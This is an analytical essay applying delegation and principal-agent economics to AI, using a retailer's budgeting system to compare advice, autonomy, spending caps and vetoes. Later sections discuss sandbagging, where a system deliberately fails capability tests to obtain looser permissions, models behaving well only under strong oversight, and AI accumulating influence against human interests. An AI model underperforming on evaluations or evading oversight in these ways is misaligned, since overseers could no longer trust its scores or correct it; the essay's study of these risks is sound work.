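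The timing also matters, because the principal has to settle on advice before the expert starts learning. If she waits to see what he has studied, she will delegate whenever their interests are close, and he can anticipate this. When ρ is below two thirds, he studies her interests just enough to make delegation attractive, then makes the decision himself. Companies usually choose a system's permissions after seeing how it works, which is closer to the case where the principal waits.

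Argenziano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how much an expert learns, using the tests described earlier. Each test now reduces the expert's payoff, and the principal can refuse to listen unless the expert has run enough of them. Suppose each test reduces the payoff of the retailer's system by 100, in the same units as the manager's loss. With autonomy, the system would stop after two tests, and the manager would lose 517. If she keeps the decision and insists on three tests, the system complies, because she would otherwise ignore it and set the budget at 50. It then reports honestly, and her loss falls to 333.

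This can work even when she can't see how many tests the system has run, although the limits on bias are tighter. In one of their examples, a single test costs too much for the decision-maker to run herself, but the expert runs it. The example corresponds to a bias of at most about $8,000 for the retailer. She fixes her responses in advance at 33 for a failure and 67 for a success, so an expert who skipped the test would have to guess between them.

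This is harder to apply to AI. The extra effort comes from an expert who bears the burden of the research and would like to do less of it. An AI system's operator usually pays for the computing, so the system may have no reason to stop testing early. If so, it could keep running tests until it knew θ almost exactly, and the manager would again get the vague advice of the baseline model unless she restricted what the system could see.

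### Capability as reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats capability as including both an agent's knowledge and its *reach*, meaning the problems and options open to it. The paper also distinguishes letting an agent handle every problem that might arise from letting it handle problems of a particular kind.

An agent may share the principal's goals and differ from her only in its beliefs. The principal *totally trusts* such an agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects at least t too. If the retailer's system forecasts a profit of at least $50,000 and the manager, knowing that it tends to be optimistic, expects only $45,000, she doesn't totally trust it. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal should be willing to delegate every problem to such an agent if and only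 if she totally trusts it. The condition covers every quantity and every threshold, so a single known blind spot violates it.

When the goals may differ too, the requirement is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should delegate every problem only if, once she has learned the agent's beliefs and goals, the agent shares all her strict preferences between options. They do this by constructing a decision problem from any disagreement. Suppose the retailer must choose between budgets of 60 and 70, but the choice takes effect only if θ is 60, and otherwise a default budget applies whichever was chosen. The manager can pick 60 without knowing θ, while the system would pick 70. More knowledge doesn't help the system meet this requirement, because with any bias above zero there is some choice that it would get wrong and the manager would get right.

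The theorem assumes that such tailor-made choices are among the problems that could arise. If the problems are more limited, a principal can accept a good deal of disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% on every day that it rains and 40% on every day that it doesn't. Someone with no other information should let this forecaster decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the bet's price. She would still disagree with him about some bets. After hearing "60%", she would pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, and he wouldn't.

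This is consistent with the worked model, where autonomy is better on average across all values of θ in one kind of decision. Even in that model, the manager should keep the smallest decisions for herself.

A principal can also have reason to delegate because the agent has greater reach, meaning access to options she lacks, even if its judgment is no better than hers. In another of their examples, a principal can choose among only three gambles and earns 0.67 on average if she chooses sensibly. An agent with the same beliefs and goals can choose among those three and two better ones, and earns 1.9. She should delegate, and would still gain if the agent kept less than 1.23 for itself. A principal should delegate even to an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, provided that the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best option.

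In their other numerical examples, the choice between delegating and deciding alone can be close. In one, an agent can rule out one of three possible payoffs before deciding, but it overvalues or undervalues the prize by an amount that the principal can't predict. She earns 2 by deciding alone and about 1.92 by delegating, so she should decide alone even though the agent is better informed. In another, they recommend delegating to a cautious expert who charges $50. The outcomes listed in their appendix don't support this, because they average a loss of about $2 for the principal, who would lose nothing by refusing the gamble. Without the fee she would gain about $23, so the expert is useful but charges too much.

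A longer reach can also make delegation worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as things an AI might bring about and a human wouldn't. They suggest treating delegation as a series of trials, from which a principal could in principle learn whether an AI's problems turn out better than her own. They add that trials become less useful as the stakes rise. This is a drawback because the problems of a system with a very long reach are the hardest for her to predict.

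| Model of capability | Effect on the choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper knowledge of a fixed problem | Favours autonomy over deciding alone, up to a ceiling | R² above 12(b/L)²; impossible if b is above about 0.289L. Advice can still win while the AI has few possible estimates |
| More AI knowledge, with an informed principal | Favours autonomy if the AI's knowledge is sufficiently more important than hers | Depends on whether she can brief the AI and whether her own knowledge grows too |
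| Better evidence for yes-or-no decisions | Advice equals autonomy; advice wins if the principal has evidence of her own | For equality, a bias small enough that she follows the advice |
| Choice of what to learn | Favours advice | Observable choice, advice settled on in advance, and large disagreements fairly likely |
| Choice of how much to learn | Favours advice | Small bias, and an AI that bears the cost of learning |
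| Longer reach | Can favour autonomy for particular problems despite misalignment | Better problems outweigh the cost of misalignment; delegating every problem needs near-perfect alignment |

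## How much discretion should the AI get if permissions can be limited?

So far the manager has had to choose between asking for advice and handing over the whole account, but she could also set a spending limit. If she lets the retailer's system spend anything up to $90,000, her loss falls from 100 to about 87. In the worked model, the right limit does better than both advice and full autonomy. It also makes some delegation worthwhile when the system is too biased to be given full autonomy.

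### The best cap

Under a cap c, the system sets its preferred budget, θ + b, if that is below c, and otherwise sets c. A lower cap prevents more overspending but makes the budget too small when θ is high.

Suppose the manager tries a cap of 95. It binds whenever θ is above 85, and in those cases θ averages 92.5, so 95 is too high. A cap of 80 binds whenever θ is above 70, where θ averages 85, so it is too low. A cap of 90 binds above 80, where θ averages exactly 90. In general, a cap binds when θ lies between c − b and L. The average over that stretch is (c − b + L)/2, and setting it equal to c gives

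c = L − b.

The system then chooses freely whenever θ is below L − 2b, which is a share 1 − 2b/L of cases, and each of these costs the manager b². In the remaining cases, θ is within b of the cap on one side or the other, and her squared error averages b²/3. Together these give

loss with the best cap = b² − 4b³/(3L).

The formula holds for b up to L/2. When b equals L/2, the cap is also L/2, which is the budget the manager would have set on her own, and the system always sets the budget at the cap. If the bias is larger, she should decide alone.

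The manager can't do better by asking the system for advice than by setting the cap. When the system could say only "low" or "high", she responded with 15 or 65. She could get the same result by permitting just those two budgets and letting the system choose between them. Advice therefore works like a list of permitted budgets, except that she can't pick the list in advance. The cap is the best possible list, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that she can't improve on it even by letting a lottery decide some of the budgets.

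The cap also makes her promise not to interfere easier to keep. If the system sets 90, she learns only that θ is at least 80. Her own best guess is then 90, so she has no wish to change it. She is tempted to interfere only when the system enters a lower number. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies principals who can only partly commit themselves. It finds that when the bias is small, for any smooth distribution of the facts, the best arrangement is still to let the agent choose anything below a threshold.

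### Wider gaps and larger biases

The table shows how the best cap changes with the range and the bias.

| Range (L) | Bias (b) | Best cap | Cases with free choice | Loss with cap | Loss from full autonomy | Loss from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.56 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 83% | 0.89 | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 98% | 0.99 | 1 | 833 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 67% | 3.1 | 4 | 12 |
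| 12 | 4 | 8 | 33% | 8.9 | 16 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 12 | 36 | 12 |

With a range of 12 and a bias of 4, the system's advice is worthless, and giving it full autonomy is worse than relying on the manager's own guess. Without a cap, she would have to ignore the system and would lose 12. With a cap of 8, she loses 8.9, because the system can still set a low budget when one is right.

If the bias stays fixed while the range grows, discretion approaches full autonomy and the cap makes very little difference. For the $1 million product launch, the retailer's system would have a cap of $990,000, which reduces the manager's loss from 100 to 98.7.

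Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, use "uncertainty principle" for the claim that delegation is worth more when the facts are more uncertain. The principle holds in the worked model when the range widens evenly around its midpoint. But they give an example with three possible states, not all equally likely, in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

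The near-total freedom in the product launch also depends on the system always overspending by exactly $10,000. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that it will spend right up to the cap whatever the facts are. The best cap then falls from $90,000 to about $80,000 for the quarterly budget, and from $990,000 to about $817,000 for the launch. However wide the range becomes, the cap never rises above about 82% of it. A small, constant risk of serious misbehaviour therefore stops discretion from approaching full autonomy, though the manager still delegates the decision.

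### When a cap is the wrong kind of limit

The manager could also ban some budgets in the middle, such as those strictly between 40 and 60. When the system wants a budget in that range, it now sets 40 if it wants less than 50, and 60 if it wants more. The ban helps her if θ is between 30 and 40, because the overspend falls from 10 towards zero as θ approaches 40. If θ is between 40 and 50, she is worse off, because the overspend can be as large as 20. The average overspend across these cases is still 10, but because it now varies, her loss rises from 100 to 133.

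The ban would be worthwhile if a θ between 30 and 40 were more than twice as likely as one between 40 and 50. Gaps can therefore be useful when the likelihood of higher budgets falls steeply. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that, for a constant bias b, gaps don't help if the probability density never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For the retailer, that rate is a 63% drop over $10,000. The condition is easier to satisfy when the bias is smaller. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) likewise shows that the principal should permit an unbroken interval of actions when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with hers.

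Holmström had already proved that an interval is best when the distribution is even and the bias is constant, as in the worked model. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change with the facts. According to Ball and Gao's history of the field, they found that an interval is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to the facts, in which case the principal should permit just two actions.

For example, suppose a timid system starts from a budget of 50 and moves only a fifth of the way towards the right one, so it wants 40 when θ is 0 and 60 when θ is 100. If it can choose freely, the manager loses 533. If it can choose only between 25 and 75, it picks 25 whenever θ is below 50 and 75 whenever θ is above 50. She then loses 208, because without the moderate options the system has to act on what it knows. The manager doesn't need to delegate here, because the system would tell her honestly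 which half of the range θ was in, and she would set the same two budgets herself.

Gaps also help when only a few states are possible. Suppose the right budget is 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, and the system's bias is 30. The manager would lose 900 under full autonomy and 600 under the best cap. If she permits only 3, 57 and 103, she loses about 22. When θ is 0, the system wants 30, which is equally far from 3 and 57, so it has no reason to choose the higher figure. When θ is 50, it wants 80, which is equally far from 57 and 103. The top figure is more than the company could ever need, but if it were any closer to 80, the system would choose it when θ is 50.

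Anesi and Seidmann show that the best permissions follow this pattern when the states are equally spaced and equally likely. They compare it to a judge telling jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise. As the number of states grows, the best list of permissions converges to Holmström's interval. A spending limit therefore suits decisions that vary by small amounts, while a short menu is better when there are only a few distinct situations.

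They also find that a less informed agent can be better than an expert with the same bias. When L is 12 and b is 4, the best cap left the manager with a loss of 8.9. A weaker system that can tell only whether θ is above or below 6 would estimate θ as 3 or 9, and its bias would lead it to choose 7 or 13. If the manager permits only 4 and 10, it chooses 4 when θ is below 6 and 10 when θ is above 6, and her loss falls to 4. The better-informed system would exploit the same menu by choosing 10 whenever θ was above 3.

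With a bias of 1, the expert is much better, since its loss is 0.89 while the weaker system's would be at least 3. But Anesi and Seidmann prove that some less informed agent does better than the expert at every intermediate bias, including in Holmström's model. Even with well-chosen permissions, the principal therefore gains reliably from extra capability only if the bias is small.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

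The best cap falls as the bias grows. This is an instance of the *ally principle*, which says that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own. Ball and Gao find the same under more general conditions, provided the agent already knows the state. Anesi and Seidmann describe the principle as a standard prediction in research on how legislatures control government agencies, though they define it as a preference for appointing less biased agents. A principal can prefer a less biased agent without giving it more discretion. In the example with three states, reducing the bias from 30 to 28 changes the permitted budgets from 3, 57 and 103 to 2, 54 and 102. The manager loses less, but the system still has only three options.

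AI developers seem to follow a similar rule. Bergemann and colleagues say AI companies typically base the degree of deployment on evaluations, and cite documents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bergemann and colleagues also treat the computer permissions that users grant an AI as a set of allowed actions, like the budgets below the manager's cap. But evaluations often test a system's capabilities as well as its aims, and the ally principle supports wider permissions only when the evidence shows a smaller bias.

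The principle can fail when the agent has to work to find out the facts. Ball and Gao study an agent who puts private effort into research that may turn up nothing. Suppose the retailer's system has no bias. If its research fails, both the system and the manager prefer a budget of 50. She can make failure worse for the system by banning budgets between 40 and 60, but the ban then adds 100 to her loss as well as the system's.

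If the system has a bias of 10, it prefers a budget of 60 when its research fails. She can ban budgets between 50 and 70, and it will settle for 50, her own favourite. In that case the ban lowers the system's payoff by 100 without lowering hers, so a biased system is easier to motivate. The bias still hurts her when the research succeeds, but Ball and Gao prove that she prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the effort the research takes falls within a certain range. The result matters little for an AI that doesn't mind doing the research.

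Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find another advantage in disagreement, which comes from different beliefs rather than different goals. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker would choose the same action if they knew the facts, but they start with different expectations. The adviser can work to find evidence, which he can withhold but not falsify. Suppose a manager expects the right budget to be about 50 and her adviser expects about 70. If he finds nothing, she will set 50, which he thinks is too low. He expects evidence to move her towards 70, so he works harder to find it. He also knows that if he shows her nothing, she may suspect him of hiding evidence that supports her view, which gives him another reason to look. An adviser who shared her expectations from the start would have neither reason to work harder.

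An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker sometimes withholds evidence, but when the disagreement is small, this does negligible harm compared with the benefit of his extra effort. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker who can choose among many advisers should pick one whose opinion differs from hers at least a little. A small difference in goals doesn't help as reliably, because an adviser who differs only in what he wants has no reason to expect the evidence to bring her closer to his view.

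This benefit disappears if the adviser gets to decide, because he could set 70 without finding any evidence and so would have less reason to look for it. Che and Kartik show that a decision-maker who delegates should choose an adviser who shares her opinion. Their result is therefore an exception to the rule of choosing the closest ally as an adviser, but not to the rule of giving closer allies more discretion.

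Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, question the common assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. They find that surprisingly many results in the field depend on this assumption, and surprisingly few on the principal's dislike of risk. The worked model makes a similar assumption, because its AI always hits its target exactly.

If some choices are less predictable than others, a manager can do better by delegating to a system whose aims are further from her own. Suppose one system has a bias of 10 but favours a new advertising channel, where actual spending varies around the target with a variance of 400. Another has a bias of 20 and uses a familiar channel with no such variation. The manager's loss is the squared bias plus the variance, so she loses 500 with the first system and 400 with the second.

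### Vetoes and intermediaries

The manager could also let the system propose a budget and keep the right to reject it. Dessein found that such a veto is usually harmful unless the conflict of interest is extreme, and the worked model can show why. Suppose last quarter's budget of 50 stays in place if the manager rejects the proposal. If the system honestly proposed 65, she would infer that θ was 55 and reject the proposal, because 50 is closer to 55. She would reject every honest proposal between 50 and 70 for the same reason.

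The system can avoid some of these rejections by making vaguer proposals. In one equilibrium, it proposes 70 whenever θ is between 50 and 70, and the manager can't tell whether accepting or rejecting would be better, and she accepts. The system also proposes 90 when θ is between 70 and 80. The final budget is never between 50 and 70 or between 70 and 90, so the veto has the same effect as banning those budgets. The manager's loss is 113, compared with 100 under full autonomy.

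A veto is more useful when the bias is large. With a bias of 30, the manager can use it to reject everything, which is better for her than giving the AI full autonomy. But a cap of 70 would reduce her loss to 540, compared with 833 if she decided alone. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that the general finding doesn't hold in another reasonable model of the two arrangements. The calculation also leaves out using a veto to stop a malfunctioning system, which may be the main reason people want one.

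Dessein also shows that the principal sometimes does best by giving control to an intermediary. Suppose L is 12 and the system's bias is 3. The manager would learn nothing from the system's advice, and she would lose 9 by giving it autonomy. She could instead give the decision to a marketing colleague with a bias of 1.5. His aims are close enough to the system's that it can credibly tell him whether θ is low or high, though he will then set a budget 1.5 above his best estimate. The manager loses 5.25 because the system's message is vague and 2.25 because of her colleague's bias, a total of 7.5. If the system's bias were 1, using an intermediary would be no better than giving the system full autonomy.

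A cap of 9 would reduce the manager's loss further, to 6. In the worked model, a manager who can set permissions in advance never needs a veto or an intermediary, because she can list the budgets that either would produce and let the system choose among them. Vetoes and intermediaries are useful mainly to someone who can't specify the permissions well enough beforehand.

Bergemann and colleagues consider giving that job to a weaker AI. Their monitor can observe the stronger system's bias but not the state. In one version, the monitor either lets the stronger system act or imposes a default action. In another, it chooses which actions to permit. The monitor may also be biased, so the human has to consider both systems' aims.

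## What happens if misalignment grows or shrinks with capability?

Autonomy became more attractive on harder problems partly because the retailer's system kept the same $10,000 bias however large the decision was. That bias is a tenth of the range when the budget can be up to $100,000 but only a hundredth when it can be up to $1 million, so the system became ten times better aligned relative to the size of the problem. If the bias instead grows with the size of the problem, autonomy can lose its advantage, and if it grows fast enough, the manager should eventually stop letting the system decide anything.

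### Why only relative bias matters

Multiplying the range and the bias by the same factor leaves the order of the losses unchanged, because every loss in the worked model is L² multiplied by a number that depends only on the relative bias, r = b/L:

| Arrangement | Loss divided by L² |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 1/12 |
| Advice with N messages | 1/(12N²) + r²(N²−1)/3 |
| Full autonomy | r² |
| Best cap | r² − 4r³/3 if r is at most 1/2, and 1/12 otherwise |

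*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the formulas for advice and the best cap with the range set to 1, so bias and relative bias are equal. Even the number of messages the system can use depends only on r.

The manager can therefore choose an arrangement without knowing how large the decision is, as long as she knows r, the bias as a share of the range. Full autonomy beats her own guess if r is below about 0.289, advice carries information if r is below 0.25, and a cap is worth having if r is below 0.5.

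### How fast the bias grows

Suppose the bias grows as a power of the range, so that b = kL^p for some constant k. The exponent p describes how quickly it grows. Each time L doubles, the bias stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1 and quadruples if p is 2. Dividing by L gives

b/L = kL^(p−1).

If p is below one, the relative bias shrinks towards zero as the problems get harder, so autonomy eventually becomes better than both advice and the manager's own guess. If p is one, the relative bias stays the same, and so does the best arrangement. If p is above one, the relative bias keeps growing until the system should have no say in the decision.

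For example, suppose one unit is $10,000, the range starts at 12 and the bias starts at 2. The range then doubles.

| Range (L) | Bias (b) | Exponent (p) | Deciding alone | Advice | Full autonomy | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | (start) | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 48 | 16 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 28 | 16 | 12.4 |
| 24 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 64 | 35.6 |

If the bias stays at 2, the manager still loses 4 under autonomy, while the loss from advice rises from 7 to 16. This is the familiar case in which a harder problem strengthens the argument for autonomy.

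If the bias doubles to 4, it remains a sixth of the range and every loss is four times what it was. The system is as suitable for autonomy as before, but a poor choice of arrangement now adds more to the manager's loss. Taking advice when she could have granted autonomy used to add 3, and now adds 12. If the range grew to 120 and the bias to 20, it would add 300.

If the bias rises to 8, a third of the range, the system's advice is worthless. Her loss is 48 whether she asks for advice or decides alone, and 64 if she gives the system full autonomy. A cap of 16 reduces her loss to 35.6. The system then chooses freely only when θ is below 8, which is a third of cases, compared with two thirds before the range doubled.

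One more doubling at this rate gives a range of 48 and a bias of 32. Goltsman and colleagues prove that once the bias exceeds half the range, as it does here, the best rule the manager could commit to takes the same action whatever the system reports. No form of advice or mediation can therefore help her either, even though the system knows exactly which budget is right.

With an exponent of two, the sensible division of labour is also the reverse of the one for a fixed bias, where the manager kept the small decisions and handed over the large ones. The bias is now L²/72, so full autonomy beats her own guess on any decision with a range below about $208,000. Between $208,000 and $360,000 she should delegate only with a cap, and above $360,000 she should decide alone.

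### How long "eventually" can be

An exponent below one guarantees that full autonomy eventually beats deciding alone, but the range may have to grow a great deal first. Suppose a system's bias starts at half its range. If the bias stays constant, the range has to grow by a factor of only about 1.7 before full autonomy is better. With an exponent of 0.5 the range has to triple, and with an exponent of 0.9 it has to become 243 times as large. Evidence that bias grows slightly more slowly than the range would therefore be a weak reason to expect autonomy to become worthwhile soon.

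Autonomy can also be the better choice while the harm it does keeps growing. If the range of the earlier system, with a range of 12 and a bias of 2, grows a hundredfold with an exponent of 0.5, the bias rises tenfold, from $20,000 to $200,000. The manager's loss under autonomy rises from 4 to 400, but the loss under advice rises from 7 to 8,000, so the case for autonomy over advice is much stronger than it was.

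### What "fixed misalignment" assumes

The result for fixed misalignment assumes that the bias is a fixed number of dollars, as when a system adds the same $10,000 contingency to every budget. But many flaws would grow with the size of the decision. Suppose the income from advertising rises with the square root of spending, and the system mistakenly counts each dollar spent as 95 cents. The budget that best meets its objective will then be about 11% above the most profitable one, whether the decision involves thousands or millions. Its bias therefore grows in proportion to the budget (an exponent of one), even though its objective stays the same and it would be natural to call its alignment fixed.

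Disagreement can also depend on circumstances. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who benefits from running a larger division, so she wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap widens when demand looks strong. In their main example, she could credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after news of weak demand but none after news of strong demand.

In the worked model, the bias may grow from one decision to the next, but within any single decision it is the same for every θ. A proportional flaw varies with θ. A system that always wants 11% too much has a small bias when the right budget is small and a large one when it is large. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) study disagreement of this kind in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* In their model, two division managers each know their own local conditions. They either talk to each other and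 make their own decisions, or report to a headquarters that decides for both. Each manager favours his own division, and his incentive to exaggerate grows in proportion to how unusual his conditions are.

Expected losses under both structures are proportional to the variance of local conditions, so more uncertainty makes the choice between them matter more but doesn't change which is better. Which is better depends on how much the managers favour their own divisions and how much the two decisions need to match. If each manager gives his own division's profits a weight of less than 17/28 (about 61%) and the other division's the rest, leaving the decisions with the managers is better however important coordination is.

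We can apply their formula for communication to the retailer. If the system always wants 10% more than the right budget and the range is $100,000, then, counting in thousands of dollars, the manager loses 98 with advice and 33 with full autonomy. If the system wants 40% more, she loses 290 with advice and 533 with autonomy. The losses are equal when the system wants exactly 25% more, whatever the range. Advice does better than in the worked model because the two sides nearly agree about small budgets, so the system can report those quite precisely. A cap is still better than either. With a system that wants 40% more, a cap of about $78,000 reduces her loss to 165.

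The best permissions are harder to identify in general when bias varies with the facts. *Random Cap* (2026) studies principals who want a rule that works under many possible beliefs about the facts. It assumes squared losses and a constant bias, and describes the constant bias as the more restrictive assumption economically. If the bias isn't constant, the principal may need a lower limit as well as an upper one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that when bias rises linearly with the state, a cap is still the best form of permission if the two sides disagree little enough at the lowest state, although the principal sets the cap's level at random.

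### Evaluations that an AI can fail on purpose

So far the manager has known how capable the system is, but Bergemann and colleagues consider what happens when she has to test it to find out. In their example, capability c is the highest action the AI can carry out. Suppose the retailer's candidate systems can spend money only on the kinds of campaign they can run, so a weak one can spend at most $50,000 a quarter and the strongest the full $100,000. All of them know the right budget, and the range is the same for every system, so a change in bias is also a change in relative bias.

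The manager doesn't know which system she has, so she evaluates it and sets a spending cap based on its score. A system can deliberately fail a test it could pass, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't pass one beyond its ability. A high score therefore proves that the system is capable, but a low score is only weak evidence that it isn't.

Every system prefers to spend more than is profitable, so it will choose the score with the loosest cap among those it can reach. If a lower score brought a looser cap, capable systems would underperform to get it. The manager can therefore learn capability from the scores only if the caps never get tighter as scores rise. Whether that restriction is acceptable to the manager depends on how bias is related to capability.

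Suppose bias falls with capability, as in one of Bergemann and colleagues' curves, b = 0.5 − 0.4c, where 1 stands for the whole range. A system that can spend $100,000 then has a bias of $10,000, and one that can spend $90,000 has a bias of $14,000. The best cap is L − b, so if the manager knew which system she had, she would set caps of $90,000 and $86,000. The stronger system could pretend to be the weaker one, but it would lose $4,000 of discretion and gain nothing. The weaker system would prefer the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. Since no system gains by underperforming, the manager does as well as if she had known its capability and bias.

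Now suppose bias rises with capability, following b = 0.4c − 0.1. The strongest system has a bias of $30,000, and the manager would like to cap its spending at $70,000. A system that can spend $80,000 has a bias of $22,000 and would get a cap of $78,000. The strongest system can therefore gain $8,000 of discretion by deliberately failing the harder tests.

If the manager announced the caps she would set with full knowledge, the loosest would be about $78,600, for a system whose own limit is exactly that amount. Every stronger system would aim for that system's score, so her graded schedule would amount to a single cap that isn't very good.

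Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, no schedule based on scores can beat the best common cap, so the evaluation adds nothing. The best common cap is a compromise between systems that should have more room and systems that should have less. It is set so that the squared gap between the cap and the top of the range equals the average squared bias of the systems able to exceed the cap. If capability is spread evenly between $50,000 and $100,000, the best common cap is about $74,900.

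Sandbagging makes little difference here. With the strongest system, the manager's loss is 547 under the common cap, compared with 540 if she could set that system's cap with full knowledge and 720 if its own limit of $100,000 were the only one. The difference is small because the systems that could exceed the cap have fairly similar biases, from about $20,000 to $30,000. Sandbagging would matter more if their biases were further apart.

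Misalignment could also grow with capability and then shrink. Bergemann and colleagues plot a curve on which the bias is $8,000 for the weakest system, rises to $48,000 for one that can spend $75,000, and falls back to $8,000 for the strongest. A manager who knew each system's capability and bias would give a system in the middle a much tighter cap than some weaker ones. If test scores determined those caps, the system in the middle would underperform to get a looser one. The best schedule therefore gives the intermediate systems the same cap. If capability is again spread evenly, every system that can spend between about $57,000 and $84,000 faces a cap of roughly $57,000. For systems that can spend more, the cap rises with the score until it reaches $92,000. The manager can give the strongest systems this extra discretion because the badly biased systems in the middle can't pass the hardest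 tests.

In each case, an evaluation helps only where a better score is evidence of better alignment. Many AI companies seem to assume the opposite in their policies. Bergemann and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, under which the company doesn't deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. That is reasonable if more capable models are more dangerous, but it gives a model whose goals would be served by wider deployment an incentive to stay below the threshold. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions or unlearning. They add that a model can behave as if it understood this incentive without actually understanding it. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving, the systems that remain may be those that misbehave only when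 oversight is weak.

They also mention methods that may expose hidden capability, such as adding a small amount of noise to a model. If these worked reliably, the manager could tighten the cap as capability rises. If bias falls with capability, the methods would not help her, because no system would be hiding capability.

### What the evaluation model takes for granted

The manager in this example doesn't know the system's capability, but she knows exactly how bias depends on it, so learning one would tell her the other. Herrmann and colleagues point out that in practice we can't be certain of either. Two systems with the same score might have quite different aims, in which case a capability test would leave much of the bias unknown.

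She might even be wrong about whether misalignment rises or falls with capability. If she believes it falls when it actually rises, she gives the strongest system a cap of $90,000 and her loss is 633, which is 86 more than the 547 she would lose under the best common cap. If she makes the opposite mistake, she holds a well-aligned system to the common cap of $74,900 and her loss is 121, which is 34 more than the 87 she would lose under the cap suited to that system. Too much trust is therefore the more harmful mistake in this example, and the evidence on how misalignment changes with capability is at least as important as the design of the caps.

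The model also assumes that a system can never exceed its permitted cap, even as it becomes capable of larger actions. If greater capability also made systems better at getting around spending limits, the caps would fail for the systems that could overspend the most.

The manager also has to keep to her own rules. This is easy when bias falls with capability, because after a high score she wants to set exactly the cap she promised. When bias rises, she can infer from a top score under the common cap that the system's bias is $30,000, and she will be tempted to cut the cap to $70,000. A system that expects the cut will underperform. Bergemann and colleagues leave for future work the problem of a designer who revises permissions in response to an AI's past actions. A company that updates its systems' permissions every few months has this problem.

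## Does misalignment in fact rise or fall as AI systems become more capable?

The measurements so far are mixed. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model keeps to its instructions much better than the previous model, but British government testers found Astra more than four times as likely to carry out an attack that nobody had asked for.

The question is hard to answer partly because hardly any test measures bias as the worked model defines it. Suppose the retailer buys a new system and wants to know whether it is better aligned than the old one. The account log shows what each system did, but a budget that is $10,000 too high could come from a biased aim or a bad estimate, so the manager has to infer the aim. The account balance shows how much damage a system could do, whatever its aim. A new system can easily be better than the old one in its behaviour, its aim or the damage it could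 do, and worse in another of these.

### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that machine learning will get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, and that these goals will drift away from what people want. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that economists have studied agents and principals for decades without finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational agent, and the principal's losses are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspects that the child would do better with cleverer ones.

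Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of what the agent does. In the worked model, under autonomy, the manager loses b² of the L²/12 that the AI's knowledge could save. That share stays the same only if the bias b grows in proportion to the range L. So if Hanson's guess is right, growing capability is no reason to move towards autonomy or away from it.

The phrase "all else equal" also matters, because the first thing Hanson lists as making agents harder to manage is relevant information that the principal can't see. In the worked model, capability is this kind of information, so by Hanson's list, a smarter agent that also knows more would be harder to manage.

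Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, looked for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal. They found two, after what they call extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists. They don't describe how they searched, so they may have missed some. They also point out that the usual model assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This rules out the accident that many AI researchers fear, in which a system finds a harmful action its owner never thought of. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions, but Carlier and Davidson found that the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. They add that the results in this literature are brittle, meaning that a small change in the set-up can reverse them, as happened several times when we changed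 how we defined capability.

They also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually large losses from delegation. He said it doesn't, because AI systems could earn ordinary *agency rents*, the extra an agent keeps because nobody can see everything it knows and does, and later use the accumulated influence against human interests. Stuart Armstrong objects in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that the economists' results depend on institutions that can enforce the agreement, and very capable AI systems might be able to defy those institutions.

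In the comments on the review, Hanson denied having called the literature strong evidence against large losses. He said he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. That is fair, but it doesn't tell us whether bias rises or falls with capability. More recent work doesn't settle this either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the framework to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and defines the loss as the gap between what the principal intended and what the whole system does. It starts from evidence that the agents' goals can diverge from their supervisor's, but doesn't measure how that divergence changes with capability.

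### Why bias might grow, and why it might shrink

The usual argument that misalignment grows with capability starts from a mistake in the objective. The retailer's developers trained its system on revenue when the company wanted profit. Suppose revenue peaks at a budget $30,000 above the most profitable one. A weak system that has learned its objective imperfectly might overspend by only $10,000, while a stronger system with the same objective finds the peak and overspends by $30,000. If the system can choose only budgets, the bias stops growing there. But an even stronger system might discover that it can raise revenue by selling goods below cost, and then the same mistake causes losses that the developers weren't watching for. Christiano has this sort of search in mind when he writes about machine learning trying huge numbers of strategies.

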